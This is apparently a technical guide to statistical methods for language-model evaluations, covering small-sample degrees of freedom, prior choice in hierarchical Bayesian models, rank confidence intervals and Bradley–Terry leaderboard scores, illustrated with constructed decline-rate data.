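An estimated variance of zero is more believable when there are many groups. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports zero variance between runs in how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, based on 4,410 values from separate runs and conditions. A refit with ordinary regression gave the same estimates, but this is no extra evidence, because a mixed model with a variance of zero is an ordinary regression.

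### Small-sample degrees of freedom

A regression that includes every term can still give too small a p-value if the analyst uses a normal distribution instead of a t distribution. With several random effects, the t distribution's degrees of freedom are no longer simply the number of models minus one.

Satterthwaite's method calculates them from how precisely the data determine the standard error. Take the version of the example in which some scenarios move all models alike. The pilot formulas gave mean squares of 1,056 for models (with 5 degrees of freedom), 1,160 for scenarios (39) and 200 for the rest (195). The variance of the average change is (1,056 + 1,160 − 200)/240 = 8.4. Its degrees of freedom are

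(1,056 + 1,160 − 200)² / (1,056²/5 + 1,160²/39 + 200²/195) = 15.8

The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 2.12, and the interval runs from −1 to 11 points. The degrees of freedom are higher than the t-test's five because about half of the variance now comes from the scenarios, and that half is estimated much more precisely from 40 scenarios than the other half is from six models. The interval is still wider than the t-test's because the standard error is 2.90 instead of 2.10.

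The Kenward–Roger method is similar but also enlarges the standard error to account for uncertainty in the estimated variances. Mandujano Reyes suggests either method for linear mixed models. The choice makes little difference with that study's 1,497 questions.

Logistic models need more caution, because standard software usually compares the ratio with a normal distribution. It also tends to use maximum likelihood, which divides the sum of squares by six instead of five and so underestimates the spread. For the constructed example, V_model would be 132/6 − 9 = 13 and the standard error √(22/6) = 1.91. The ratio would be 2.6, with p = 0.009 under a normal distribution, whereas the t-test on the same six changes gives p = 0.06. So an analyst who correctly includes a varying condition effect can still overstate the evidence by accepting the default settings.

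### How the prior drives the answer

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before the data come in. Multiplying the prior by how well each possible value fits the data gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. The analysis averages over all plausible values of the between-model standard deviation, so there is no need to fix it at zero or any other single value.

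Between-model standard deviations of 2 and 8 points each fit the six changes roughly 40% as well as the best-fitting value, which is near 4. The prior therefore strongly influences which values count as plausible. The table compares three priors for this standard deviation, using the six changes, an error variance of 9 and a flat prior for the average.

| Prior (constructed data) | Median between-model SD | Average change, 95% interval | A2, pooled | D, pooled | True change of a new model, 95% interval |
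|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.1 | −1.1 to 11.1 | +9.8 | +0.2 | −10 to 20 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 5 | 4.0 | 0.2 to 9.8 | +9.2 | +0.8 | −6 to 16 |
| Half-normal, scale 2 | 2.4 | 1.7 to 8.3 | +7.6 | +2.4 | −2 to 12 |

The uniform prior makes all standard deviations equally likely. The half-Cauchy prior puts half its probability below 5 points and half above, with a long tail that allows for very large standard deviations. The half-normal prior with a scale of 2 puts 95% of its probability below 4 points.

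With the same data, the interval for the average change includes zero under the first prior and excludes it under the other two. The probability that a new model shows no rise is 19%, 14% or 6%, depending on the prior. Anyone who sees such a table before choosing a prior can pick the one that gives the conclusion they want.

The standard reference on this choice is Andrew Gelman's 2006 paper *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*. Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation and, when there are few groups, using the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy. Six models are near the border between the two cases, so it makes sense to report results under both priors.

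The paper also warns against a once popular default, the inverse-gamma prior on the variance with two tiny parameters. This prior looks vague but has a sharp peak close to zero. With both parameters at 0.001, the probability that the between-model standard deviation in the example is below 1 point is 23%. Parameters of 0.00001, which make the prior look even vaguer, raise that probability to 33%. Data from six models can't correct for this, because values near zero fit the changes fairly well.

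The best source for the prior's scale is earlier experiments on the same kind of behaviour, if they report how much the effect varied between models. Without them, a researcher can consider which values would be surprising. Few people would expect one short change to the instructions to raise the decline rate by 40 points in one model and lower it by 40 in another, which rules out very large standard deviations. Small ones are harder to rule out in advance, so a tight prior needs a better justification than a wide one.

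### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, promotes hierarchical Bayesian models for such data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach and demonstrates it in three case studies.

The main hierarchical structure has three levels. A model's number of correct answers in a subdomain, such as one coding benchmark, follows a binomial distribution. The log-odds of a correct answer in the subdomain vary around the model's value for the whole domain (coding or reasoning). The domain values vary around the model's overall value, and the overall values vary around a mean shared by all models. Each level has one standard deviation, which controls how strongly the estimates are pooled.

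This structure nests domains within models, although the models answer the same questions. It has no term for a benchmark that is hard for every model. In the second case study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both do much worse on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, than on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and the equations treat the two gaps as unrelated. For the constructed experiment, an analyst would have to add the scenario terms v_s and b_s.

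In the second case study, which has two models, the standard deviation between models has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. At the decline rates of the constructed example, this is about 2 points, the tightest prior in the table above. It assigns 95% probability to standard deviations below 0.2, although Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative. They use the same prior for the difference between domains in the first case study, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. That gap of 1.8 in log-odds is almost impossible under the prior. The estimates for the two domains stay close to the data only because they are based on 1,257 and 6,768 questions. The prior would have far more influence on estimates for six models with a standard error of 3 points each.

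Luettgau and colleagues also say that conventional error bars are too narrow, because standard errors are smaller than the Bayesian intervals. But they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which should be about twice as wide. For coding, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. For reasoning, both run from 83% to 85%. With this much data the two approaches give nearly the same intervals, and the case study gives no reason to distrust the ordinary ones.

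The third case study is more relevant to repeated runs on few models. It has 11,650 observations of four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with 10 repeats per task. Most tasks were either always or never solved. A plain binomial model can't fit so many extremes, so Luettgau and colleagues also fit a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each combination of model, task and setting. These rates have a similar role to r_ms in the logistic model above. The beta-binomial model did better on WAIC, a measure of expected accuracy on new data.

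They interpret the same comparison as evidence that more reasoning effort improves performance. But the winning model is beta-binomial and the one without an effect of effort is binomial, so the comparison does not isolate that effect. A fair comparison would use a beta-binomial model without it. The estimates for individual language models are more informative. Effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels and o1 on easy and medium tasks. The other two language models ran at only one level of effort, so the evidence concerns two models, both from OpenAI. The equations also give each language model its own average effect of effort, so they do not estimate how much effort would help a new one.

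The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary page presents reliable results from small data sets as a main benefit. The paper uses "low data" to mean fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, for instance when each run of an agent is expensive. Pooling can help there, because results on many other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few runs. Having few models is a different problem, because there are no other groups of models to inform the estimate. None of the case studies checks how often the intervals are right by deleting data or simulating data from known true values, so even the claim about few runs rests mainly on general statistical theory.

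One of Luettgau and colleagues' recommendations could mislead in small studies. They conclude that two models perform equally well if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely within the wider one. Suppose one model declines 20 of 40 independent requests and another declines 240 of 400. Their intervals run from about 35% to 65% and from 55% to 65%, so the models would count as equivalent under this rule. But the difference is 10 points, with an interval from −6 to 26. The less data there is on one model, the more easily the two pass as equivalent. It is better to calculate the posterior for the difference itself and check whether it lies within a range of differences too small to matter.

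The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software advises users to explore their data and propose candidate models before they start. This is good advice because the package's default settings could otherwise determine the result.

### Which effects should vary between models

*DEPART* uses a Bayesian model partly because many combinations of language and benchmark have a single observation, and maximum-likelihood software often fails to converge on such sparse data. It includes all two-way interactions among model, benchmark and language but omits the three-way interaction, which can't be separated from noise with only one score per combination. The constructed experiment has 15 responses per combination of model, scenario and condition, which is enough to estimate c_ms.

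The study lets only the effect of tokenizer fertility (pieces per word) vary between models. Earlier research had found that different tokenizers penalize different languages. On reasoning benchmarks, the standard deviation of the fertility effect across models is about 6 accuracy points. According to the limitations section, with seven models, the prior shrinks the separate effects "aggressively". The true variation could therefore be larger.

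The study gives two reasons for not letting the other effects vary between models. It reports that letting them vary did not improve predictions for languages left out of the analysis, and it argues that the other features are properties of the language alone, so separate effects would imply that "each model has its own typology". The second reason is unconvincing. A language's distance from English may reduce performance less in a model trained mainly on Indian languages, as two of the seven are, than in other models, even though the language is the same. The second reason also doesn't apply to the study's strongest predictor, how similar a model's internal representation of a language is to its representation of English, because this similarity differs between models. As for the first reason, predictions for new languages don't show how much an effect would vary in new models.

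On reasoning, the effect of representational similarity is 9.4 accuracy points per standard deviation, with a 90% interval from 7.4 to 11.6. If this effect varied between models as much as the effect of fertility does, the interval would be roughly twice as wide, about 5 to 14 points, and would still exclude zero. The effect of how well-resourced a language is has an estimate of 3.7 points and an interval from 0.2 to 7, so with similar widening it would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

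The general rule is to let an effect vary between models if the study uses it to make a claim about models in general. In the constructed experiment, that is the effect of the condition.

### Choosing an approach

Fixed effects are preferable when the claim is about the models in the study. The regression then has a separate term for each of the six models' baselines and condition effects, with random effects only for scenarios and wordings. It needs no assumption about how models vary, and a comparison of A1 with B2 doesn't depend on the other four.

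For estimating the average effect in a balanced experiment with few language models, a t-test on one change per model is hard to improve on. A hierarchical model with a varying condition effect and the right degrees of freedom gives the same answer but is easier to get wrong. It becomes worthwhile when the language models have unequal numbers of responses, when some scenarios are missing for some of them, or when there are a dozen or more and the variation between them is of interest.

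A Bayesian model with a stated prior is preferable when the researcher wants to use only a handful of language models to get pooled estimates or forecast another model's result, or when the software estimates a variance as zero. The prior supplies information that six models can't, and readers who disagree with it can substitute their own. Researchers should choose the prior before seeing the results, and state it in points as well as log-odds so that readers can judge it.

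A study should report three checks, whichever hierarchical model it uses. The first is prior sensitivity, meaning results under at least one wider and one narrower prior, as in the table above. If the conclusion depends on the prior, the study should state this next to the main result.

The second check leaves out one model at a time. Without D, the average change in the constructed example is 6.4 points, with a t interval from 1.1 to 11.7. Without A2, it is 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 8.9. The estimated between-model standard deviation ranges from 3.0 to 4.9 points depending on which model is left out. Leaving out whole developers is also worthwhile. Without A1 and A2, the average change falls to 2.25 points, less than half of the original estimate.

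A stricter version predicts the omitted model from the rest. Without A2, the prediction interval for a new model runs from −9 to 17 points, which includes the 12 points measured for A2. An interval this wide would include almost any realistic result, so passing this test is weak evidence for the hierarchical model.

The third is a posterior predictive check. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate many new data sets and compares them with the real one on features that matter. For decline rates, an obvious feature is the number of scenarios in which a language model accepts every request. If a language model declined each request with a probability of 25% in every scenario, it would accept all 15 requests in 1.3% of scenarios, or about half a scenario out of 40 on average. If the real data contained 20 such scenarios, the analyst would immediately see that the regression needs scenario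 effects. Luettgau and colleagues mention posterior predictive checks but do not carry them out.

These checks are good at finding errors in the parts of the hierarchical model that have many observations, such as the spread of scenarios. They reveal much less about whether the language models' condition effects follow a normal distribution. Six values drawn from a normal distribution often look skewed or seem to include an outlier, so simulated data sets will resemble the real one even if the true distribution has two separate groups, such as language models with and without a particular kind of safety training.

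## Put intervals on ranks

Readers will put the models in order whether a study reports raw or pooled estimates. In the first condition of the constructed example, the order from lowest decline rate to highest is A2, A1, D, C, B1, B2. But A2's rate is only 2 points below A1's, and the gap between any two models has a standard error of about 4 points, so another 40 scenarios could easily put A1 first. A rank interval shows this uncertainty by giving, for each model, the range of ranks that the data do not exclude at a stated confidence.

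### Error bars and order

Many leaderboards show an error bar beside each score and leave readers to see which bars overlap. With the standard errors of 4.6 and 5.5 points used earlier for A1 and B2, their separate 95% intervals run from 11% to 29% and from 24% to 46%, so they overlap. Yet the paired interval for the gap runs from 7 to 23 points, which puts B2 above A1. The separate intervals don't overlap only if the gap exceeds 1.96 × (4.6 + 5.5), or about 20 points, whereas a gap of just 8 points is significant in the paired test.

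*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks systems that work out the meaning of ambiguous words, warns against judging order by overlap for this reason. It also reports that the opposite case, in which two intervals don't overlap but the paired test finds no difference, is more common in its results. This can happen only if the test corrects for multiple comparisons or is based on a different method from the intervals. Otherwise, when two 95% intervals don't overlap, the gap between the scores is more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. The paired standard error is never larger than that sum, so the paired test also finds a difference.

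Checking for overlap is not always cautious, though. Suppose 20 models are equally good, and their scores are uncorrelated and equally precise. Any two models' intervals then have a 0.56% chance of not overlapping. There are 190 pairs, so on average about one pair will look separated.

The underlying problem is that ranks change in jumps, as *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) explains. If A1's true rate were 3 points lower, its rank would change from 2 to 1, but the same change in B1's rate would leave it in fifth place. The width of a score interval therefore can't be converted into a number of ranks. A rank interval has to be based on the differences between the models' scores, because only those determine the order.

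### Count the models clearly above and below

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe an algorithm from a 2013 report by the statistician Sture Holm, who also devised Holm's correction. With rank 1 for the lowest decline rate, it works as follows:

1. For every ordered pair of models, test whether the first has a lower decline rate than the second. Six models give 30 one-sided p-values.
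2. For each model, take the five p-values for the claim that another model has a lower rate. Apply Holm's correction to these five at the 2.5% level and count the significant results.
3. Do the same with the five p-values for the claim that another model has a higher rate.
4. The rank interval runs from one plus the count in step 2 to the total number of models minus the count in step 3.

If two models truly have lower rates than B1, B1 can't rank better than third. The interval misses B1's true rank only if at least one significant result is false, and the 2.5% levels limit the probability of this to 2.5% at each end.

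For B1, the tests in step 2 look like this:

| Model compared with B1 (constructed data) | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors | One-sided p | Holm cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 13 | 3.25 | 0.0006 | 0.0050 |
| A1 | 11 | 2.75 | 0.003 | 0.0063 |
| D | 9 | 2.25 | 0.012 | 0.0083 |
| C | 7 | 1.75 | 0.040 | 0.0125 |

B2 has a higher rate than B1, so it can't count as significantly lower. A2 and A1 are significantly lower, and Holm's procedure stops at D, so the best possible rank for B1 is 1 + 2 = 3. In step 3, only B2 has a higher rate, and the gap of one standard error is far from significant, so the worst possible rank is 6 − 0 = 6. Without a correction, D would also have counted as significantly lower, and the interval would have been 4–6 instead of 3–6.

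No model has a lower measured rate than A2, so its interval starts at 1. Among the models with higher rates, B2 is 4.25 standard errors above A2 and B1 is 3.25, and both differences are significant. C is next at 1.5 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.067, which is not significant. Two of the six models are therefore significantly worse than A2, so its interval ends at 6 − 2 = 4.

The table gives the intervals for all the models, together with wider ones that hold for all six at once.

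| Model (constructed data) | Decline rate | Interval for one model | Interval for all six at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 18% | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| A1 | 20% | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| D | 22% | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| C | 24% | 1–5 | 1–6 |
| B1 | 31% | 3–6 | 2–6 |
| B2 | 35% | 5–6 | 4–6 |

### One named model or all of them

The intervals in the third column have marginal coverage, which means that each one contains its model's true rank in at least 95% of studies. The chance that at least one of the six is wrong could still be as high as 30%. Simultaneous coverage means that all six intervals contain their models' true ranks in at least 95% of studies.

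A researcher can get simultaneous coverage by applying Holm's correction once, to all 30 p-values, at the 5% level. Only four comparisons are then significant: A2, A1 and D have lower rates than B2, and A2 has a lower rate than B1. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2017), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, use Tukey's method instead. Its cutoff of 2.85 standard errors, or 11.4 points, gives the same four pairs. They reject step-down refinements of Tukey's method because nobody has proved that these protect against getting the direction of a difference wrong, and ranks depend on direction.

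The choice between marginal and simultaneous coverage depends on whether the researcher picked the model before or after seeing the results. A researcher who chose A2 beforehand can use the marginal interval. But the claim that A2 declines least usually comes from picking the winner after seeing the results. Any of the six models could have come out best, so that claim needs simultaneous coverage.

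Al Mohamad and colleagues count every model whose simultaneous interval starts at 1 as a candidate for first place. In the example these are A2, A1, D and C, so the data rule out only B1 and B2. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), an article about a software package for rank inference, extends the idea to the best two, three or more. The set for the best *k* contains every model whose interval starts at rank *k* or better. For the two lowest decline rates, the set contains every model except B2.

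Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimate ranks for ten models in each of ten categories of prompt, using people's votes between pairs of answers. For prompts labelled "Specificity", the interval for Grok-4 contains only rank 1, and they take this to establish that Grok-4 dominates. However, this is one of 100 intervals with marginal coverage. If each had exactly 95% coverage, five would be wrong on average. Grok-4 attracted attention because its interval was so narrow, so the claim needs a simultaneous interval, which they derive but do not report for these categories.

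Both kinds of coverage also assume that the researcher analyses the data once, at a planned sample size. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 items. With a single planned analysis, Holm-based rank intervals were wrong in about 3% to 4% of runs. Recalculating them 200 times as results came in produced at least one error in 30% of runs with an exact test and 51% with a z-test.

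For each ordered pair of models, their alternative measures the evidence that the first is better by how much money an imaginary gambler would have after betting, item by item, that it will outscore the second. If the first model is not better, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the initial stake. For each possible ordering of the models, including ties, the method averages this money over all comparisons that contradict the ordering, and discards the ordering once the average reaches 20 times the stake. It then reports only what is true in every remaining ordering. In the simulation it was wrong in 1.6% of runs despite the 200 looks. Early in an evaluation, however, it confirms fewer differences than a conventional analysis planned for that moment.

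### Why resampled ranks fail under ties

A more obvious way to get a rank interval is to bootstrap the ranks. The researcher ranks the models on thousands of resamples of the 40 scenarios and takes the middle 95% of each model's ranks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports bootstrap rank ranges for its leading systems. In the constructed example, the method would give about 1–4 for D and 4–6 for B1. Both intervals are one rank narrower than the marginal intervals from the tests.

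The narrower intervals are not trustworthy if some models are tied or nearly tied. Suppose all six models truly decline equally often. One of them still comes last in the original data by chance. The bootstrap resamples scenarios from that same data, so this model tends to rank low in the resamples too, and it reaches first place only if it moves ahead of all five others in the same resample. Chance differences in the original sample are thus treated as real, which makes the intervals too narrow and too close to the observed order.

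Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) measured the size of the problem in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* by simulating 10 or 30 models, with and without ties. The results below are averages across intervals with nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 98%.

| Method | Coverage without ties | Coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the ranks | 98% | 66% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | over 99% | 98% |

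With ties and uncorrelated models, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true rank between 71% and 77% of the time for 10 models and about 57% of the time for 30. Using 200 observations per model instead of 10 hardly helped with 30 models, because more data do not break a true tie. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested a bootstrap method meant to produce intervals that all contain the true ranks at once in 95% of simulations. With ten nearly equal institutions, this happened in only 37%.

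These percentages depend partly on what counts as a tied model's true rank. If A2, A1 and D were tied for the lowest rate, Khosravi and Huo would give each of them rank 1. Al Mohamad and colleagues would give each of them all the ranks from 1 to 3, as would Neuhof and Benjamini. Neuhof and Benjamini count an interval as correct only if it contains all of those ranks, which is a demanding standard when many models are tied. The intervals based on tests meet either standard as long as no significant result is false, because the tests then don't separate tied models.

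The tests do produce wider intervals than the bootstrap. With 30 models, no ties and only 10 very noisy observations per model, the ends of a 95% interval from the tests were 14.5 ranks apart on average, compared with 6 for the bootstrap, which still had 96% coverage. The bootstrap would be the better choice if a researcher could be sure that no models were tied, but researchers usually want a rank interval because some models are nearly tied.

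*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes that bootstrapping the differences between units works, but that percentiles of bootstrapped ranks lose their coverage when units are tied, unless only two units are ranked. Chetverikov and colleagues base the intervals for all the differences on the largest chance error among them, as the Romano–Wolf correction does, and then count the intervals that exclude zero. Neuhof and Benjamini caution that the *csranks* software assumes normal distributions and does not suit small samples.

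An older remedy, from *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009), is to draw bootstrap resamples that are smaller than the dataset. The extra noise in these resamples hides chance differences between tied models. The researcher has to choose the resample size, and how small a gap must be to count as a tie depends on that choice.

### The unit on MMLU

A pairwise test needs a unit of inference, and the choice of unit can matter more than the correction. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini used 15 models' answers to questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 100 prompt variants. They sampled 100 questions per subject and computed marginal rank intervals from paired t-tests with three units of inference.

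| Unit | Number of units | What would be new in a repeat | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 570,000 | Nothing but chance variation | One rank per model |
| Prompt variant | 100 | Prompts | Much the same |
| Subject | 57 | Subjects and their questions | Overlapping |

The three analyses give the same average scores and the same gaps between models, and differ only in their standard errors and degrees of freedom. With subjects as units, three models could rank fourth, because the gaps between models vary much more from subject to subject than from prompt to prompt. The smaller number of units doesn't explain this, since 57 randomly chosen prompt variants gave results consistent with those from all 100.

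Someone who wants to know which model has more general knowledge should therefore use the intervals based on subjects. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because some subjects, such as virology and clinical knowledge, are closely related and may not be independent draws.

When the models were ranked on each subject separately, almost all were indistinguishable in virology, but they formed several distinct groups in clinical knowledge. Neuhof and Benjamini classed 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative because at least 14 of the 15 models could have been among the top three. They then ranked the models on the other 30, reserving part of the 5% error rate for the selection step. The resulting ranking shows only how the models compare on subjects that separate them. Using the same answers to select subjects and rank models also favours subjects where chance exaggerated the differences.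 They also mention a safer option, which is to select subjects with one half of the data and rank models with the other.

### The rank on a new task

A rank confidence interval describes a model's position on average over tasks. Someone choosing a model for one new task may care more about its rank on that task. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini construct a rank prediction interval for this purpose. The method is conformal, so its guarantee comes from the order of past results instead of an assumed distribution.

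Suppose A1's rank intervals on seven kinds of task were 1–2, 2–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–6 (again constructed data). The method sorts the seven lower ends (1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4) and the seven upper ends (2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6) separately. With N tasks and an allowed error of α, it takes

- the lower end in position (N + 1) × α/2, rounded down, and
- the upper end in position (N + 1) × (1 − α/2), rounded up.

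For an α of 50%, these are the second-lowest lower end and the sixth-lowest upper end, so the prediction interval is 2–5.

If the new task comes from the same source as the seven old ones, the lower end of its interval is equally likely to take any of the eight positions in the combined order. It therefore falls below the second-lowest old one with a probability of at most 2/8, and the upper end exceeds the second-highest old one with at most the same probability. The chance that either happens is at most 50%. The new task's interval could also miss the true rank, with a probability of 5%, so the prediction interval has a guaranteed coverage of 45%.

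This is a weak guarantee, but Neuhof and Benjamini use the same settings in both of their applications. Their prediction intervals are best read as the typical range of a model's ranks. A stronger guarantee needs more tasks, because with N tasks the interval spans all the ranks if α is below 2/(N + 1). If the task-level intervals have an error rate of 5%, the guaranteed coverage can be at most 70% with seven tasks and about 91% with 47. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, actual coverage was well above the guaranteed level, typically 70% to 99% with an α of 50%.

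The guarantee requires exchangeable tasks, meaning that the new task could just as well have been any of the old ones. Neuhof and Benjamini tested the method on MMLU by setting aside ten subjects at random and predicting ranks from the other 47. Average coverage on the ten was at least 45% for every model. Random selection makes the subjects exchangeable, so the test gives little evidence about coverage on a subject that MMLU's creators did not think of. Similarly, intervals for decline rates based on tedious and harmful requests have no guarantee for a different kind of request, such as one to help shut down another model.

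More data does not always narrow a prediction interval, because the interval includes the real variation in a model's rank between tasks. In simulations with ten models and moderate noise, going from 10 to 200 observations per task reduced the average width from 84% of the maximum to 46%, because the rank on each task became clearer. Going from 20 to 60 tasks then reduced it only to 45%, because additional tasks give a more precise estimate of the variation in rank without reducing it.

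Two models can also have the same prediction interval for different reasons. On TabArena, a benchmark of prediction models for tabular data, RealMLP and CatBoost have identical intervals. CatBoost's rank is uncertain on most data sets, while RealMLP's rank varies a lot between data sets and is clear on some but uncertain on others. Intervals for single tasks show this difference, so a study should report them too.

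### Margins and groups

With enough data, almost any two models differ significantly, even if the difference has no practical importance. A researcher can test whether the gap exceeds a margin, rather than zero, and treat models within the margin as equivalent. Neuhof and Benjamini used a margin of 2 percentage points on MMLU. The rank intervals then overlapped for every choice of unit, even single responses, which had given each model its own rank without the margin.

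In the constructed example, a margin of 4 points means subtracting 4 from each gap before dividing by the standard error. The marginal intervals become 1–5 for A2 and A1, 3–6 for B2, and 1–6 for D, C and B1. They still cover the true ranks, because a model that is more than 4 points below another does rank below it. The researcher should base the margin on what difference matters in practice and fix it before seeing the results. If the margin is chosen from the data, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend using a separate part of the data to choose it.

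To show that two models are equivalent, the whole interval for the gap between them has to lie within the margin. Failing to show that the gap exceeds the margin is not enough. The gap between A2 and A1 is 2 points, and its 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% test in each direction, runs from about −5 to 9, so it does not fit within a margin of 4 points on either side. With the same gap, the study would need about 430 scenarios to show equivalence.

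When the data do not support single ranks, a study can report groups. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* groups its leading systems without a strict order. Khosravi and Huo define tiers more formally. A model's tier is one plus the length of the longest chain of confirmed differences above it. In the example, no model is confirmed to decline less than A2, A1, D or C, so these form tier 1. A2 is confirmed to decline less than both B1 and B2, which form tier 2.

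Tiers guarantee only that a model in tier 2 does not truly rank first. C is in a higher tier than B2, but the simultaneous tests do not confirm that C declines less. Readers may also assume that models in the same tier are equivalent, although 40 scenarios may be too few to tell B1 and B2 apart. It therefore helps to list the confirmed differences as well. In the example, four of the 15 pairs have a confirmed difference.

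Models can also fall into only a few tiers on real benchmarks. Khosravi and Huo applied their method to the 20 highest-scoring of 395 models on MMLU, presenting the questions in random order. After half the questions, the method had confirmed about half of the 190 pairwise differences, and the 20 models formed three tiers on average. By the end it had confirmed 99% of the differences, but these results apply only to the questions in the benchmark.

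## Read rankings built from head-to-head votes

The comparisons so far start from a rate for each model, such as a decline rate, but some of the most widely read rankings have no such rates. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. The ranking is based entirely on these votes. It compares specific models, so they are fixed effects, and the sample consists of the votes and the prompts and voters behind them.

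### The Bradley–Terry model

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that met weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i and sets

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model twice as strong as its opponent therefore wins two thirds of the votes. With θ_i = ln π_i, the equation becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

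The log-odds that model i beats model j are θ_i − θ_j, so log-odds add across comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, even if no votes compare A and C directly.

To estimate the scores, let w_ij be the number of votes for i over j. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = Σ w_ij × ln P(i beats j), summed over all ordered pairs

The fitted scores make ℓ as large as possible. Setting its slope with respect to each θ_i to zero gives one equation per model:

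Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij × P(i beats j)

Here n_ij is the number of votes between i and j. Each model's number of wins must equal the number the scores predict against the opponents it met. With only two models, the solution is θ_1 − θ_2 = ln(w_12/w_21).

Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

R_i = (400/ln 10) × θ_i + constant = 173.7 × θ_i + constant

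Early versions of Chatbot Arena updated models' scores after every vote, just as chess ratings change after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that such running scores never settle on the true values, while scores fitted to all the votes at once do, provided true values exist.

The constant is arbitrary because adding 100 points to every score changes no probability, so the votes determine only the differences between scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chatbot Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points. (The paper's conversion formula multiplies the scores by 400 directly, which is correct only for base-10 log-odds.) A score of 1,400 therefore means nothing on its own, and if every model improved equally,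 no score would change. An interval for one score is an interval for the gap between that score and whatever the analysis holds fixed.

### What a lead of 10 points means

A lead of 10 points gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^−0.025) = 51.4%, which is 1.44 percentage points above an even split. With n direct votes and no ties, the standard error of the winning share is about 0.5/√n. The 95% interval excludes 50% once 1.96 × 0.5/√n falls below 0.0144, which takes about 4,600 votes. With that many votes, a study of two models that truly differ by 10 points would find a significant difference only half the time. For 80% power, 1.96 becomes 2.80 and the number of votes rises to about 9,500.

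| Lead in points | Share of decisive votes won | Direct votes for an interval to exclude a tie | Direct votes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 49 | 100 |

On a large leaderboard, most of the evidence for comparing two models comes from their votes against other models. If a model has m fairly even votes against opponents whose scores are well known, its own score has a standard error of about 347/√m points. The gap between two such models has twice the variance of either score, so each model needs about 9,300 votes before a 10-point lead rules out a tie.

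### How ties and pairings enter

The basic model has no ties, so a leaderboard has to add a rule for them. Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose one model wins 40 of 100 votes, loses 25 and ties 35. Counting ties as half-wins gives odds of 57.5 to 42.5, a lead of 53 points. Dropping the ties gives odds of 40 to 25, a lead of 82 points. The two rules produce different scales, so the 51.4% above applies exactly only when the analysis drops ties. If 35% of votes are ties counted as half-wins, a 10-point lead means winning 52.2% of the decisive votes.

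The choice of pairings is harmless if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Every matchup provides evidence about the same scores, and sampling a pair more often only makes the estimate of the gap between them more precise. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) gives models with higher scores or wider intervals a greater chance of appearing, and states that reweighting the votes keeps the scores unbiased. But if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, no set of scores fits every matchup, and the result depends on how much weight each matchup gets.

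### Neighbours that may be tied

LMArena's policy requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. By the formula above, the interval for a model with 1,000 votes is about ±22 points. Adjacent models on the leaderboard often differ by less than 22 points.

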